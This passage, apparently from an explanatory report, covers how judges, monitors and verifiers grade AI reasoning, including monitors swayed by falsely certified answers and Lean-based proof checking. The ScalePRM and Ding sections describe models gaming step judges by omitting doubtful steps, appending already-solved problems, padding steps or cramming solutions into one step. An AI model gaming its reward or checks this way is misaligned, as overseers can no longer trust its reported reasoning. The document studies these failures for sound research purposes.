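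The most relevant test uses the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that have correct answers but flawed steps. Averaged over the four problem sets, a judge that Math-Shepherd's developers trained on completions found the error in 14% of these solutions, and one trained on human labels found it in 38%. Zhang and colleagues trained their two final judges only on examples where the completions and a language model agreed on where the first error was. These judges found the error in 54% and 58% of the solutions. The averages are rough because one of the four sets contains only seven such solutions.

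More recent judges have the same weakness. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), judges caught between 70% and 94% of flawed solutions that reached wrong answers, but only 42% to 68% of those that reached correct ones. They were good at noticing circular arguments but caught missing reasoning in only 18% to 49% of cases.

### Judges that know the answer

A developer who has an answer key might also give it to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on the 237 physics traces from their audit. Eight language models, which they call monitors, checked the traces for errors under different conditions. In one condition, the monitors received only the problem and the trace. In another, they also received the correct answer, certified as correct, with a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

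With the certified answer, monitors caught more errors only in traces with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces with a correct answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796; random guessing would score 0.5. A program that flagged every trace whose answer differed from the key, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.888 but missed all 24 flawed traces with correct answers.

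The researchers then kept the traces the same and changed only the certified answer. They took 82 traces with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The monitors flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the exact error without seeing an answer. It passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one.

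Certifying a wrong answer as correct also made monitors flag sound reasoning more often. Across 50 sound traces, the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor flagged a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion, even though the reference labels counted that step as valid. Stronger monitors were affected too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces with wrong answers when it was given no answer, but only 19% when those wrong answers were certified as correct.

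This looks like outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants rated the same medical decision lower when the patient died, although they knew the odds the physician had faced. The comparison is a little unfair to the monitors, because a wrong final answer proves that something went wrong, while a death after a reasonable operation doesn't. Yeadon and colleagues note that relying on the certificate can be rational, since a reliable one is evidence about whether the trace contains an error. It is harder to excuse dropping a correct diagnosis of a specific step, or inventing an error in a sound step, because the certificate doesn't change the trace.

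For training, a program should check final answers against the key and discard the wrong ones. The judge then has to find flawed reasoning in the remaining traces, and the monitors were weak at this. On traces with correct answers, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it. An average monitor without the answer would remove about half of the 24 flawed traces, but also about 45 of the 130 sound ones, so the flawed share would fall only from 16% to about 12%. The best monitors would discard fewer sound traces, since Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 4% of them. Most of the 24 errors were also harmless, so missing them may not matter much.

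### Learning to please the judge

Even a fairly good judge can become a bad reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Ding and colleagues found this when they tried an alternative to the penalty in FAPO, rewarding the share of a trace's steps that came before the first error. A ten-step solution with its first error in step 7 would score 0.6, while a version that left out the doubtful steps and went straight to the conclusion could score 1. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, and missing reasoning is what step judges are worst at detecting. Its accuracy improved faster than with an outcome reward at first, but then stalled.

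*ScalePRM* (2025) describes other ways a model exploited its judge:

- When the judge scored the whole response without format rules, the model attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it had already solved. The judge gave it full marks.
- When the average score of the steps counted towards the reward, the model wrote more and more steps. Padding works because one bad step in five gives an average of 0.8, and one in twenty gives 0.95.
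- Under another scheme with no penalty on the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step.

A judge can also reward a style of writing. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini as a judge of reasoning with fixed, automatic checks. Two other language models rated the reasoning higher after training with the automatic checks. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini often wrote as if thinking aloud, perhaps because the judge scored self-questioning as careful reasoning. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they cover only what someone has written a rule for.

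Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, mixed the two kinds of reward in different proportions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They used GPT-4o to classify errors. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and the share of logically valid traces in a sample of 45 questions.

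| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

According to the paper's abstract, rewarding only the steps gave more valid reasoning than rewarding only the answer, but the paper's results show the opposite. On 45 questions, 10 traces (22%) were valid when only the steps were rewarded, and 18 (40%) when only the answer was, a gap that could be chance. When a small reward for the answer was added to the reward for the steps, 60% were valid. The gap between 22% and 60% is too large to be chance, so the small reward may have made the reasoning more coherent. The model with the best accuracy had the worst traces, which were long, repetitive and often contradictory.

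This reward also tests process supervision only imperfectly. A step can match a number in the reference solution without being valid, and a correct solution that takes a different approach may get no credit. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so even the steps-only reward depended partly on whether the final answer was correct.

### Grading whole proofs

Proof problems have no short answer to match, so only the reasoning can be graded. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade proofs, starting with ones that mathematicians had scored. The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. In training, it received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematician's.

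That reward had the same weakness as an outcome reward, in that a verifier could earn it by luck. If the verifier gave a bad proof the right score, it got full marks even when the faults it reported didn't exist. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

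The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Leaving aside formatting, its reward is

$$R = 0.76 \, s + 0.24 \, \bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr) \, m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This gives the model a reason to look for its own mistakes and fix them before it finishes. Without such training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

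As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used further checks to confirm any faults it reported. If the checks confirmed no faults, the proof got a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human markers altogether.

Mathematicians marked the final system's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. In Guo and colleagues' audit, models trained with outcome rewards gave 13 correct answers to IMO problems, none with sound reasoning. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the reward, because they used different problems and DeepSeek's system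 used far more computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. But DeepSeek's results do show that a model can learn to write long arguments that experts accept.

Repeated checking protects against one-off luck, just as resampling does. A verifier that misses a certain fault half the time, independently on each attempt, will almost never miss it 64 times in a row. But if it never detects that kind of fault, 64 checks are no better than one, and automatic labels could make the problem worse by marking the faulty proofs as perfect.

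### Proofs that a program can check

A program can check a formal proof without relying on a model's judgment. Mathematicians write the statement and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result. A Lean proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 can use the fact that 16 × 4 equals 64, but not a general rule for cancelling matching digits, because that rule is false and so can't be proved.

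Until recently, writing proofs in this form took too long for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives the old rule of thumb as 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would have taken people about 132,800 hours, but OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

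In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a formal check should catch.

But Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem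 in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The code therefore doesn't establish the conjecture, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The code was correct for what it covered, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it covered everything.

Because of small details in translation, a formula that looks right on paper may also mean something different in Lean. For example, if Lean treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0. A developer who uses Lean as a reward should therefore set the statement before training and let the model write only the proof. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by proving something easier. Xena also recommends further tests for AI-written code, partly because Lean has had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let it accept a false proof.

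A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself by studying them.

When developers use formal proofs for training, the checker verifies only the Lean code, not the ordinary-language reasoning that a model usually writes first. A reward for a valid proof is therefore still an outcome reward for that reasoning. The final proof is sound, but the reasoning before it may contain false claims, lucky guesses or thoughts about how to get around the checker. The reward-hacking experiment with GPT-4o-mini showed that training can spread such habits even when every final program in the data is free of hacks.

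Most reasoning has no formal version. A checker could catch medical errors like those in Jiang and colleagues' study only if someone had written the relevant physiology in a formal language, and much of medicine relies on weighing evidence rather than on proof. Developers in such fields still depend on people or language models to judge the steps.
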